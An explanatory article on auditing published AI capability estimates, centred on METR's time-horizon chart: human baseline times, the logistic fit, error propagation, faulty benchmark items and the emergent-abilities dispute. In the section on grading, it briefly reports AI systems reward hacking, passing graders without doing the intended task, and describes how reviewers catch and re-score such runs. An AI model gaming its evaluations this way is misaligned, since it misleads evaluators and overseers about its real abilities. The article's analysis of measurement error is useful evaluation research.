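# Auditing the measurements behind published estimates of AI capability and risk

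## What lies behind a headline figure about AI, and what does an audit examine?

An estimate of AI capability is a number that summarizes what an AI system can do, such as the share of a problem set it solves, the length of the tasks it can finish, or how much faster a research team works with it. Estimates of AI risk often start from the same numbers. People usually quote one headline figure and leave the measurements behind it in an appendix or a data file. These inputs include how long people took to do a task, which answers counted as right, and which runs the researchers kept. Auditing an estimate means checking its inputs and the assumptions that connect them, and recomputing the estimate where they fail.

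Probably the best-known headline estimate is the time horizon published by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In January, METR (2026) released revised figures. The time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The AI systems were the same, but METR had changed the collection of tasks, some of the human times, some of the scoring and the software that ran the tests.

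Revisions like this matter because many people rely on the number. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* compared METR's chart to Moore's law, and that the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders and has presumably persuaded investors about future returns. Release decisions also depend on such figures. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that many AI developers have promised to choose a system's safeguards based on its measured capabilities.

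### From a task to a headline

That 2025 paper introduced the time horizon and reported a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. It takes several steps to get from a set of tasks to such a figure, and a further step to turn a series of figures into a forecast. Each step requires someone to make a judgement call.

The first step is to choose tasks. METR used 170, ranging from multiple-choice questions that take one second to jobs that take about 30 hours. In one, the test-taker writes a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, gave three reasons for this in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The dangers that worry METR involve those skills, developers concentrate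 on them, and a program can check the answers. But work that a program can check is tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear success criteria or a changing environment. The average was 3.2, while writing a good research paper would score somewhere between 9 and 15.

Next, METR times people doing the tasks. It pays these baseliners, professionals with about five years' experience on average, and adds bonuses for success and speed. The data-conversion script has a human time of 56 minutes. Where several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times (multiply the n times together, then take the nth root), so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. Times of 30 and 120 minutes give 60 this way, compared with 75 for the ordinary average. METR excludes failed attempts. Where it has no usable success,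 a researcher or expert estimates the time. Nguyen and Fithian say this happened for 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite. Human times also depend on who does the task. On a few issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The resulting human times are themselves disputed.

Then the AI system attempts each task several times, because its results vary from run to run. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task; METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record, gives six. The system works inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Evaluators have to judge how much effort to put into tuning this set-up. METR's engineers spent two to three weeks each tuning it for two of the models in the paper, and ran the others with at most minor changes.

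A grader, in this case a program, marks each attempt. The conversion script either works or doesn't, but other tasks return a score on a scale, so someone has to set a pass mark. For a group of eight-hour research-engineering tasks, METR set it at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Partial progress below that mark counts as zero. In a side analysis, Kwa and colleagues kept the partial scores instead, which roughly doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, to nearly two hours. They think this overstates recent systems because averaging half marks is easier than matching a person half the time, and that seems right.

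Reviewers overturn some passes because the system satisfied the grader without doing what the task intended, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several reviewers then judge whether the system took a legitimate shortcut or cheated, and decide whether to re-score the run.

METR fits a curve to the resulting table of human times and pass rates, reads off the horizon, and plots the horizons of successive systems against their release dates. A straight line through the logarithms of those horizons gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. Kwa and colleagues extended the line to a horizon of 167 hours, one working month, and estimated that systems would reach it between late 2028 and early 2031. This extrapolation assumes that the past trend will continue, and the paper acknowledges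 that most of its uncertainty about the future comes from possible changes in the growth rate and from whether the tasks resemble real ones. Forecasters then build on the result. For example, *i underestimated ai capabilities again* starts from the historical doubling rate, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raises the median guess to 24 hours.

### The formula

For any one AI system, the curve is

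logit p = a − b · log₂(t)

where p is the probability that the system succeeds and t is the task's human time, here in minutes. The logit of p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number a describes how well the system does on a one-minute task, because log₂(1) = 0. The number b is the amount of log-odds that the system loses each time the task doubles in length.

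At the 50% horizon success and failure are equally likely, the odds are 1, and the logit is 0. So a = b · log₂(t), which gives

t = 2^(a/b)

For an invented system with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, a/b = 7 and the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, a little over two hours. The same curve predicts success on 92% of attempts at 8-minute tasks, 77% at 32 minutes and 23% at 512 minutes. The 80% horizon uses logit 0.8, about 1.39, in place of 0. The exponent becomes (4.2 − 1.39) / 0.6, or about 4.7, and the horizon falls to 26 minutes. The 50% horizon is therefore about five times the 80% horizon, which is roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found in real systems.

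A 50% horizon of 128 minutes is often misread in two ways. The 128 minutes is how long the tasks take people, and the AI system may need far less time. The 50% is a success rate across tasks of about that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

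The formula itself assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and that two numbers can summarize everything a system can do on the suite.

### Replication, reanalysis and audit

People who doubt a headline estimate can go about checking it in different ways, and it helps to keep the words apart.

A replication collects new data. Kwa and colleagues tried one by applying their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems for which annotators had already estimated the difficulty. Horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

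A reanalysis keeps the old data and changes the method. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, replacing the straight line with a flexible curve. They found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI, so a tenfold jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A reanalysis may also uncover a mistake. METR (2026) reported in a March note on its modelling assumptions that a term in its fitting code had flattened the curves. Removing the term cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

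An audit checks the inputs to an estimate, and the SWE-bench exercise includes a small one. Kwa and colleagues suspected the annotators' times were off, so they had people do four of the problems labelled as taking under 15 minutes. These took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, whereas the replication had treated such problems as 3.9-minute tasks. Underestimating the times for easy problems lowers the measured horizons of weak systems more than those of strong ones, which makes progress look faster than it was. Four problems are a very small sample, but better curve-fitting would not have revealed this error. Nguyen and Fithian say they assume the human times are sound. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but any errors in those times carry over into their improved estimates.

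Revisions tend to mix audit corrections with other changes. In January METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53, of which 26 received new human completion times. Its reasons included confusing instructions, faulty scoring and openings for reward hacking. Those changes were audit work, but METR also added 73 tasks in the same release, so the changes in the published horizons can't all be corrections of errors. METR explains the new growth rate by saying that the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

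### Kinds of error

Random error scatters measurements in both directions around the true value. METR estimates in its March note that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Averaging the times of more people reduces this error.

Systematic error pushes measurements in the same direction, so more data of the same kind won't remove it. For example, discarding failed human attempts underestimates how long a hard task takes people, because those who finish are often the quick ones. Kwa and colleagues expect this to affect long tasks most. Baseliners' unfamiliarity with the work has the opposite effect, lengthening their times, but the two biases don't necessarily cancel.

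Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often things happen. If a curve gives a system a 90% chance of success on each of a hundred tasks, the system should succeed on about ninety. METR's curve is not fully calibrated on very short tasks, where it predicts near-certain success but systems still occasionally fail. Calibration also applies to ranges. Out of many 95% intervals, about 95 in 100 should contain the true value.

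Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. A reader may take METR's chart to show "ability to develop software", but the number estimates performance on one particular suite of tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is large and growing. His evidence includes company data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates that by October 2026 agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. By contrast, METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the start of that year, was already about 12 hours.

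The objection is serious, but some of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI count different people's hours. METR uses the time a task takes someone new to the problem, while OpenAI's figures presumably reflect researchers who know the code. The contractors in METR's small comparison needed 5 to 18 times as long as such people. An audit of both sets of human times could test that explanation, but it could not establish that tidy tasks represent untidy ones. That requires different tasks, which METR has begun to build. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November, and the new material includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, AI systems designed evaluations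 for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful.

### Four ways to overturn an estimate

An estimate can be wrong in a way that matters for one purpose and is harmless for another.

The level of a headline figure can change. METR's January revision changed its estimates for individual systems by anywhere from −57% to +55%. The estimated length of tasks GPT-5 could manage rose from about two and a quarter hours to more than three and a half.

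The ranking of systems can change, although it didn't in January. The seven systems with published horizons in both versions kept their order, but the later GPT-4's lead over the earlier one shrank from about three minutes to almost nothing. Changing the tasks altogether has a stronger effect. On METR's original suite, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet had twice the horizon of GPT-4o, while on SWE-bench Verified GPT-4o was very slightly ahead.

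Revising the measurements can also change the trend. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because the estimated horizons of older systems went down and those of newer ones went up, though the new value is still inside the old confidence interval. Errors in the trend affect forecasts far more than errors in level. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a 39-minute horizon that doubles every 218 days reaches one-month tasks in about 4.8 years. That date would be 0.6 years later if every horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

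Finally, even a small change in an estimate may be enough to reverse a verdict on whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After reading METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it already (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's benchmark-based estimate of the speed-up as 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier Anthropic document had reported 1.7, and METR attributes the difference to the fact that it included unreleased models. If the threshold had been 1.8, the choice of models would have decided whether Anthropic had crossed it.

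## How does an error in an input reach the headline figure?

An error in the human times can change only the level of a horizon, or it can also change the trend. Which of these happens depends more on the error's pattern than on its size. The common patterns are simple enough to work through by hand.

### The same error everywhere

Suppose every recorded human time is too long by a factor of k. If k = 2.3, a task recorded at 230 minutes actually takes 100. Correcting the times doesn't change which tasks the AI systems pass or fail. In the formula logit p = a − b · log₂(t), dividing every t by k lowers a by b · log₂(k) and leaves b unchanged. The 50% horizon, 2^(a/b), and the 80% horizon are therefore both divided by k.

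This happens to every system equally. The ratio between any two horizons stays the same, and so does the doubling time D. But systems now need log₂(k) more doublings to reach any given length, so the forecast date slips by

delay = D · log₂(k)

For k = 2.3 and D = 4 months, the delay is 1.2 × 4 = 4.8 months, whether the target is a day's work or a year's.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the revised version of their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues write that even if their measurements were off by a factor of 10, the trend would lead in under a decade to agents that can do many software tasks that take days or weeks. At their revised doubling time of 207 days, an error of that size shifts the forecast by 688 days, or just under two years. The claim therefore holds up, provided the error is the same factor at every task length.

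An unlucky choice of tasks has a similar effect. An unusually easy set raises the horizons of all systems together, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their line more than any single point on it. A single point can be very uncertain. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The delay formula is also useful for checking other people's claims. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Moss adds that this shifts timelines by no more than about a year, since it only changes the level. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's 80% horizon falls from about 21 minutes to 0.8 when the full spread of difficulty counts. That is a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings, and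 at Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months it comes to 20 months. Moss's own table agrees with the formula: on an exponential trend, month-long tasks at 80% success move from February 2029 to October 2030. (The correction itself is in dispute. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model had put recent 80% horizons at twice METR's values.)

### An error that grows with task length

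Now suppose that the true time is related to the recorded time t by

true time = c · t^g

A system with a recorded horizon h has a true horizon of c · h^g. Each time h doubles, the true horizon grows by a factor of 2^g, so if the recorded horizon doubles in time D, the true horizon doubles in time D/g. If g is below 1, progress is slower than the chart shows.

With c = 1, g = 0.9 and times in minutes, the recorded times of one-minute tasks are correct, but a task recorded at 30 minutes really takes 21, and one recorded at 16 hours takes about 8 hours. A published doubling time of 4 months becomes 4.4 months. For a system with a published horizon of four hours, the published trend reaches one working month (167 hours) in 21.5 months, and the corrected trend reaches it in 27.4. This delay of nearly six months is longer than the delay from the 2.3-fold error above, although no task of up to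 30 hours is off by more than a factor of 2.1.

With c = 1, the delay is D · (1/g − 1) · log₂(H), where H is the target in minutes, so the delay keeps growing as the target gets longer. It is 7.5 months for a working year of 2,000 hours. With g = 0.8, even the one-month target is delayed by 13 months.

An error that varies with task length is the dangerous case for forecasts because it is easy to miss. A time estimate that is off by a factor of 1.4 on a 30-minute task looks like ordinary variation between people. If an auditor re-times tasks of only one length, the result is a single correction factor, which a constant error could also produce. To distinguish the two, the auditor needs accurate times at two very different lengths, and the longest tasks are the most expensive to time.

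The annotators' times for SWE-bench Verified probably contain an error of this kind. The revised paper puts the doubling time for 2024 systems at 143 days on METR's own tasks, about twice the 70 days on SWE-bench. If the annotators' errors explained the entire gap, g would be 70/143, or about 0.49. The four re-timed problems took a geometric average of more than eight times the assumed length, so the annotations would then have to become accurate at about four hours, which is at least plausible. The gap may also have other causes.

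*Think Fast* (2026) estimates horizons for AI systems that answer without writing out their reasoning. Using only tasks with measured human times lowered most horizons slightly and lengthened the doubling time, as a g below 1 would. This is only a hint, because dropping the other tasks also removed whole benchmarks and the resulting estimates are very noisy.

Real errors need not follow a power law. An error confined to one range of task lengths would make the trend appear faster or slower only while systems pass through that range. The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes has the same effect, even if the human times are perfectly accurate.

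### Scatter in the human times

Random scatter comes in two kinds, and they affect the horizon differently.

In classical error, the measured time scatters around the true time. Timing only one person on a task produces classical error, because that person may be unusually quick or slow. In Berkson error, the true time scatters around the assigned time. This happens when someone labels a group of tasks "one hour" but the individual tasks take anywhere from 30 minutes to two hours.

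Classical error in recorded task times pushes horizon estimates away from the average task length. Some tasks have very long recorded times because the baseliner was slow, so the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be shorter than recorded. A strong system that passes them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. The opposite happens with the shortest recorded times, so weak systems get too little credit.

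To put numbers on this, count time in doublings, that is, as log₂ of minutes. Let μ be the average task length, τ the standard deviation of the true lengths and σ the standard deviation of the errors, and assume both are normally distributed. The share of the recorded variation that is real is

r = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

A task recorded at w has an expected true length of μ + r · (w − μ). The fitted curve becomes flatter, and a system whose true 50% point is x appears at

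w = μ + (x − μ) / r

Suppose the average task takes 32 minutes (μ = 5) and r = 0.8. A system with a true horizon of 512 minutes (x = 9) appears at w = 10, or 1,024 minutes, so noise alone doubles its measured horizon. A weaker system with a true horizon of 8 minutes appears at 5.7 minutes. The true gap between the two systems is 6 doublings, but the chart shows 7.5. Purely random errors can therefore produce the length-dependent case, with g = r, and a published doubling time of 4 months would correspond to a true one of 5 months.

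Berkson error leaves the 50% point roughly unchanged. If a system passes half of the tasks labelled two hours, some of those tasks are really shorter and some longer, and the extra passes on the shorter tasks offset the extra failures on the longer ones. The error still flattens the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon. For the invented system with a 50% horizon of 128 minutes, a scatter of 1.5 doublings would reduce the 80% horizon from 26 minutes to about 21.

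*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines whether AI agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao measures the horizontal distance, in doublings, between the success curve for a single run and the curve for two runs of the same task both succeeding. In a related lemma, Zhao proves that classical error inflates this distance by a factor of 1/r, while Berkson error doesn't change it. In Zhao's worked example, the inflation is 5.8% with an error of 1.13 doublings (METR's estimate for a single timed person) and 10.9% with 1.51 doublings (METR's estimate for an expert's guess).

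Those percentages describe the distance between two curves, so it would be wrong to subtract them from a time horizon. But the same r appears in the formula for the 50% point, and Zhao's figures imply that it is about 0.95 or 0.90. If a system's horizon is 32 times the average task length (five doublings), classical error would inflate the horizon by roughly 20% to 45%. If the horizon is near the average, the error would have almost no effect. This fits METR's finding in its March note that noise in the human times made little difference to 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5.

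METR tried to remove the effect of noise in the human times with SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). The analyst adds more noise to the times, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on the lower figure, because adding that much noise left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and raised it by 150% in others.

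Zhao also points out that adding artificial noise makes the curve rise even if the original errors were Berkson errors, in which case SIMEX corrects a bias that was never there. In an example with normally distributed errors, Zhao finds that SIMEX over-corrects the distance between the curves by 5.5% and 9.9% at the two noise levels. METR's data probably contain both kinds of error. The errors in timed attempts look classical, while those in a careful expert's best guesses may be closer to Berkson, since the true values scatter evenly around a good guess. An auditor can't tell how large the error is from passes and failures alone, and has to measure it separately, for example by having several people do the same task.

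### Faulty items

Benchmarks with right and wrong answers have a different problem. Suppose a share e of the items is faulty, because the answer key is wrong or the grader rejects correct work. The observed score is

s = (1 − e) · v + e · f

where v is the system's accuracy on the valid items and f its pass rate on the faulty ones. Solving for v gives

v = (s − e · f) / (1 − e)

If f is unknown, it must still be between 0 and 1, so v is between (s − e)/(1 − e) and s/(1 − e), with any limit below 0 replaced by 0 and any limit above 1 replaced by 1. With a score of 70% and 10% faulty items, the true accuracy is between 66.7% and 77.8%. This range requires no assumption about the faulty items, but e must be their share of the whole benchmark. An audit that looks only at items most systems fail will usually find a higher share.

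Excluding faulty items can change rankings if systems pass those items at different rates. If 10% of items are faulty, system A might score 72% overall and system B 70%. If A passes half of the faulty items and B passes a fifth, A's accuracy on the valid items is 74.4% and B's is 75.6%. A could gain this advantage on faulty items if it saw the wrong answer key in training. If both systems pass faulty items at the same rate, their order stays the same and the gap on valid items is slightly wider than the published one.

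Faulty items also hide progress near the top of the scale. If a fraction e of the items is faulty and systems always fail them, no system can score above 1 − e. With 10% faulty items, a system that improves from 90% to 99% on the valid items makes a tenth as many mistakes on them, but its published score rises only from 81% to 89%. A score of 95% on such a benchmark means that the system passes at least half of the faulty items, which is a good reason to look for leaked answers.

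### Scoring rules and "emergent" abilities

Even with perfect answer keys, the scoring rule can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose an answer takes 30 steps, and the grader accepts it only if every step is correct. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.90, the whole answer is right about 4% of the time (0.90³⁰). Raising the probability per step to 0.99 increases that to about 74%.

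A pass mark can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of a model's scale. If the benchmark reports only whether the score exceeds a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at the scale where the score crosses that threshold.

This mechanism was central to a well-known dispute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The idea was alarming for AI safety because a dangerous ability might then appear without warning.

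Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They assumed that the probability p of getting one token right rises smoothly with model size. If an answer has L tokens and all must be right, accuracy is about p^L, which stays near zero as models grow and then rises sharply. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L · (1 − p), which falls gradually. The p^L formula treats mistakes on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and his colleagues acknowledge that the mistakes aren't independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

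"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the idea on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Under exact-match accuracy, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers appeared suddenly in the larger models. When the same outputs were rescored by how many tokens needed changing, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero performed above chance. A test with too few questions can miss such low accuracy. In the 30-step example, a system with 0.80 accuracy per step gets the full answer right about once in 800 attempts, so a 100-question test will most likely record a zero.

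Schaeffer and colleagues examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. For Google's LaMDA models, the sudden jumps in performance disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome. They also created new "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by picking a suitable cut-off for success.

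Schaeffer and colleagues make a weaker claim than their paper's title implies. They write that large language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier reports look like mirages. Quanta Magazine reported at the time that other scientists thought the work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

Later experiments support those doubts. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice benchmarks throughout training. They plotted performance against training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of against model size. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all started to improve once the loss fell below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which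 Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. The models' knowledge of the biographies changed abruptly at certain model sizes and at certain proportions of biographies in the mix, and smoother metrics did not remove the jumps.

Part of the disagreement is about what "emergence" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that researchers use the word for sudden jumps in accuracy and also for abilities nobody explicitly trained a model to have. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes a middle position, that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learned.

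Schaeffer and colleagues' work gives auditors a useful test, which is to rescore the same outputs with a finer measure. If the jump disappears, a forecaster should extrapolate the finer measure. The all-or-nothing score isn't wrong, though. When a job or an attack needs 30 correct steps, people will experience the change from 4% to 74%.

### Several errors at once

The simplest way to see which inputs matter is to change one at a time and recompute the headline figure. Kwa and colleagues did this for the date when AI systems can do one-month tasks, with 10,000 random perturbations for each source of error, including the choice of tasks, the choice of AI systems, the statistical settings and the human completion times. Their forecast centred on mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

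They multiplied each task's human time by its own random factor. This simulates scatter but doesn't test for a bias that grows with task length, because independent errors on 170 tasks largely cancel out when the trend is fitted. Testing for that bias would require drawing one value of g per simulation and applying it to every task.

Another check of this type is to leave out one AI system at a time. In *Think Fast*, the doubling time barely changed unless the system left out was GPT-3.5. Removing that early model made the doubling time much longer, though its uncertainty interval still included the original estimate.

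Checking errors one at a time misses interactions between them. In METR's work on Claude Opus 4.6, correcting for noise cut the 12-hour horizon by 36%. Giving all systems the same slope b, without the noise correction, cut it by about 30%. If the two corrections were independent, applying both would give about 5 hours 20 minutes. METR applied both and got 7 hours 51 minutes, because the shared slope had already removed most of the noise's effect.

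A joint simulation draws values for all the uncertain inputs together, recomputes the headline figure, and repeats this thousands of times. If an error that tasks share is drawn separately for each task, it will average out and the interval will be too narrow. An input that the analyst treats as exact adds no uncertainty to the interval. Moss's model estimates the ability of systems and the difficulty of tasks jointly but takes the human times as known, and Moss says the intervals are too narrow for that reason.

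A simulation also needs a probability distribution for every input. When no data support one, it's more honest to give bounds. For example, on METR's standard fit, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would be about 12 hours if all the noise in the human times were Berkson error, and about 7 hours 38 minutes if it were all classical error and SIMEX worked as intended. METR can't rule out a reduction between 0% and 60%.

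The shape of future growth needs the same treatment. Moss fitted four curves to METR's data, and they matched it about equally well. AI reaches 50% success on month-long tasks in September 2028 if growth is exponential, in January 2028 on a power-law curve and in November 2027 on a quadratic one. On the fourth curve, which levels off, it almost never does. Averaging these dates would require weights, which would be Moss's opinion. A METR researcher suggested that data going back to 2019 would favour exponential or slightly faster growth, but when Moss added the older data, the four curves still fitted about equally well.

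## How reliable are the human completion times behind the time-horizon chart?

METR has timed people on most of its short tasks but very few of its long ones, and only the long ones can show differences between the newest AI systems. Critics also fault METR for dropping failed attempts, timing only a few people per task, paying them by the hour and giving them code they have never seen. Most of these choices shift the chart's estimates up or down more than they change its trend, and at least one makes AI look less capable than it is.

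### How a task gets its time

For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues used just over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on the shortest tasks, which take seconds, and in 286 of 558 (51%) on the longer software and research tasks. METR had someone complete every task at least once to confirm that it was doable. But METR's own staff made many of those attempts, and others took place under different conditions, so METR left them out of the timings. As a result, a task can be known to be doable but have no measured time.

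The choice of average also matters, because times vary so much from person to person that the ordinary average would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean. One of the paper's main authors gives this figure in a list of clarifications published by METR, and adds that conventions of this kind could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. The author thinks applying them consistently mattered most, which protects the trend.

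Some of the completion times are experts' estimates rather than measurements, and estimates are more common among the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, wrote that "something like only 5/30" of the longest tasks had measured human times, and was surprised that critics didn't discuss this more. Across the whole suite, 29% of tasks, or about 66, have estimated times. If 26 of those are among the 31 long tasks, the other 40 are among the 197 shorter ones. Estimates would then account for about five in six long tasks, compared with one in five shorter tasks.

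This makes comparisons between recent systems fragile. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the "guesstimated" times as one reason not to take the latest horizons literally. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 and had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5. If experts had guessed twice the true length for the 12-hour tasks and the right length for the five-hour ones, the newer system's horizon would be six hours, and the improvement would shrink from 2.4-fold to 1.2-fold. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, includes six hours, but METR gets such intervals by resampling tasks and attempts, so they don't allow for a shared bias in the human times.

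The long-run trend is less sensitive to errors in these times. The METR author points out that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that varied with length wouldn't change the doubling time much. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, so if the recorded times drifted steadily until the longest tasks were off by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the doubling time would change by about 8%. However, the author also reports a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could mislead METR about how much progress accelerated in 2025.

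### Failed attempts

METR ignores failed attempts on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. The obvious alternative is survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Here, it would treat a failure after five hours as evidence that the task would take that person longer.

Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in three, and a third gives up after five. METR would record the geometric mean of the two successful times, about 2.4 hours. If people's times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with METR's standard deviation of 1.13 doublings, the typical time that best fits all three results is about 3.7 hours.

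The METR author agrees that using survival analysis to account for failed human attempts would lengthen the measured times. Longer human times mean longer AI horizons, so a critic who wants METR to count the failures is arguing, perhaps unintentionally, that AI systems are more capable than the chart shows.

How much longer the times should be depends on how many of the 272 failures came from people who were making progress but ran out of patience. They would have needed more time to finish, whereas someone who misread the instructions and submitted the wrong thing after an hour provides little information about the task's length. METR's argument applies only to the second kind of failure.

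### Who the baseliners are and what they earn

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes the harshest case against the human times. The times for HCAST, the collection that supplies 97 of the original 170 tasks, came from 140 engineers recruited mainly through the professional network of METR's employees. They made 563 attempts, about four each. Witkin calculates that METR had about three successful timings per task, presumably more for easy tasks and fewer for hard ones. He calls it "unscientific in the extreme" to generalize from so few people, all from one social network, to software engineers in general.

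The small number of people timed on each task is the lesser problem. If one person's time has a typical error of 1.13 doublings, the average of three people has an error of about 0.65 doublings, or a factor of 1.6 in either direction. That's a large error for a single task, but the METR author says that adding independent noise to the human times had minimal impact on the results. The exception is systems whose time horizons are far above the average task length. The errors also aren't completely independent, because one slow engineer can lengthen the recorded times of several tasks.

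Whether METR's baseliners are representative depends on whom they should represent, and more data wouldn't fix an unrepresentative group. METR describes them as skilled professionals. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they aren't a sample of all software engineers, and the METR author says that top engineers, such as employees of AI labs, would be faster. If lab engineers took half as long on every task, every horizon would halve when measured in their time. At a doubling time of four months, that would delay any forecast by four months, but the trend would remain.

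Witkin also objects to how baseliners were paid. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so the longer they took, the more they made. They could also earn two bonuses, both based on the average time that all baseliners spent on the task. The bonus for succeeding was half the hourly rate for that time, and the bonus for being the fastest was the full rate.

For someone on $80 an hour, with an average time of four hours, the bonuses come to $160 for success and $320 for being fastest. An extra hour of work earns $80. Anyone with a decent chance of being fastest has a good reason to hurry, but someone who has already fallen behind does not. So Witkin is right that the scheme could lengthen some of the times, which would make AI look more capable than it is.

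METR has worried about a different effect, which is that the incentives were too weak to get people to finish long tasks. Because METR drops failed attempts, weak incentives would shorten the recorded times. The two effects work in opposite directions, and the pay rates alone aren't enough to tell which is larger. Paying a second group a fixed fee for the same tasks would be a fairly direct way to find out.

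### Context, and the guessed times on SWE-bench

METR's human times are meant to represent someone who knows the field but not the particular task. An employee knows more, such as which part of the code caused a similar bug last year and whether the organization wants a quick patch or a thorough fix. If outsiders need 5 to 18 times as long, as the contractors did on issues from METR's own code, a five-hour horizon in an outsider's time corresponds to between 17 minutes and an hour in a maintainer's. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals 9 to 17 months of progress.

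Kwa and colleagues tested whether the contractors' or the employees' completion times better predict AI performance on those issues. When they used the contractors' times, the AI systems performed about as well as their horizons on the main suite predicted. That makes sense because, like the contractors, an AI system is seeing the code for the first time. An employer deciding whether to give work to an AI system instead of an experienced employee should still use the employee's time.

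Confusing the time a task takes an engineer who knows the code with the time it takes an outsider can also change the trend, which is probably why the doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was so short. Annotators sorted its software problems into four groups by estimated time: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. They were supposed to estimate the time for an engineer who already knew the code, which would understate an outsider's time most on easy problems.

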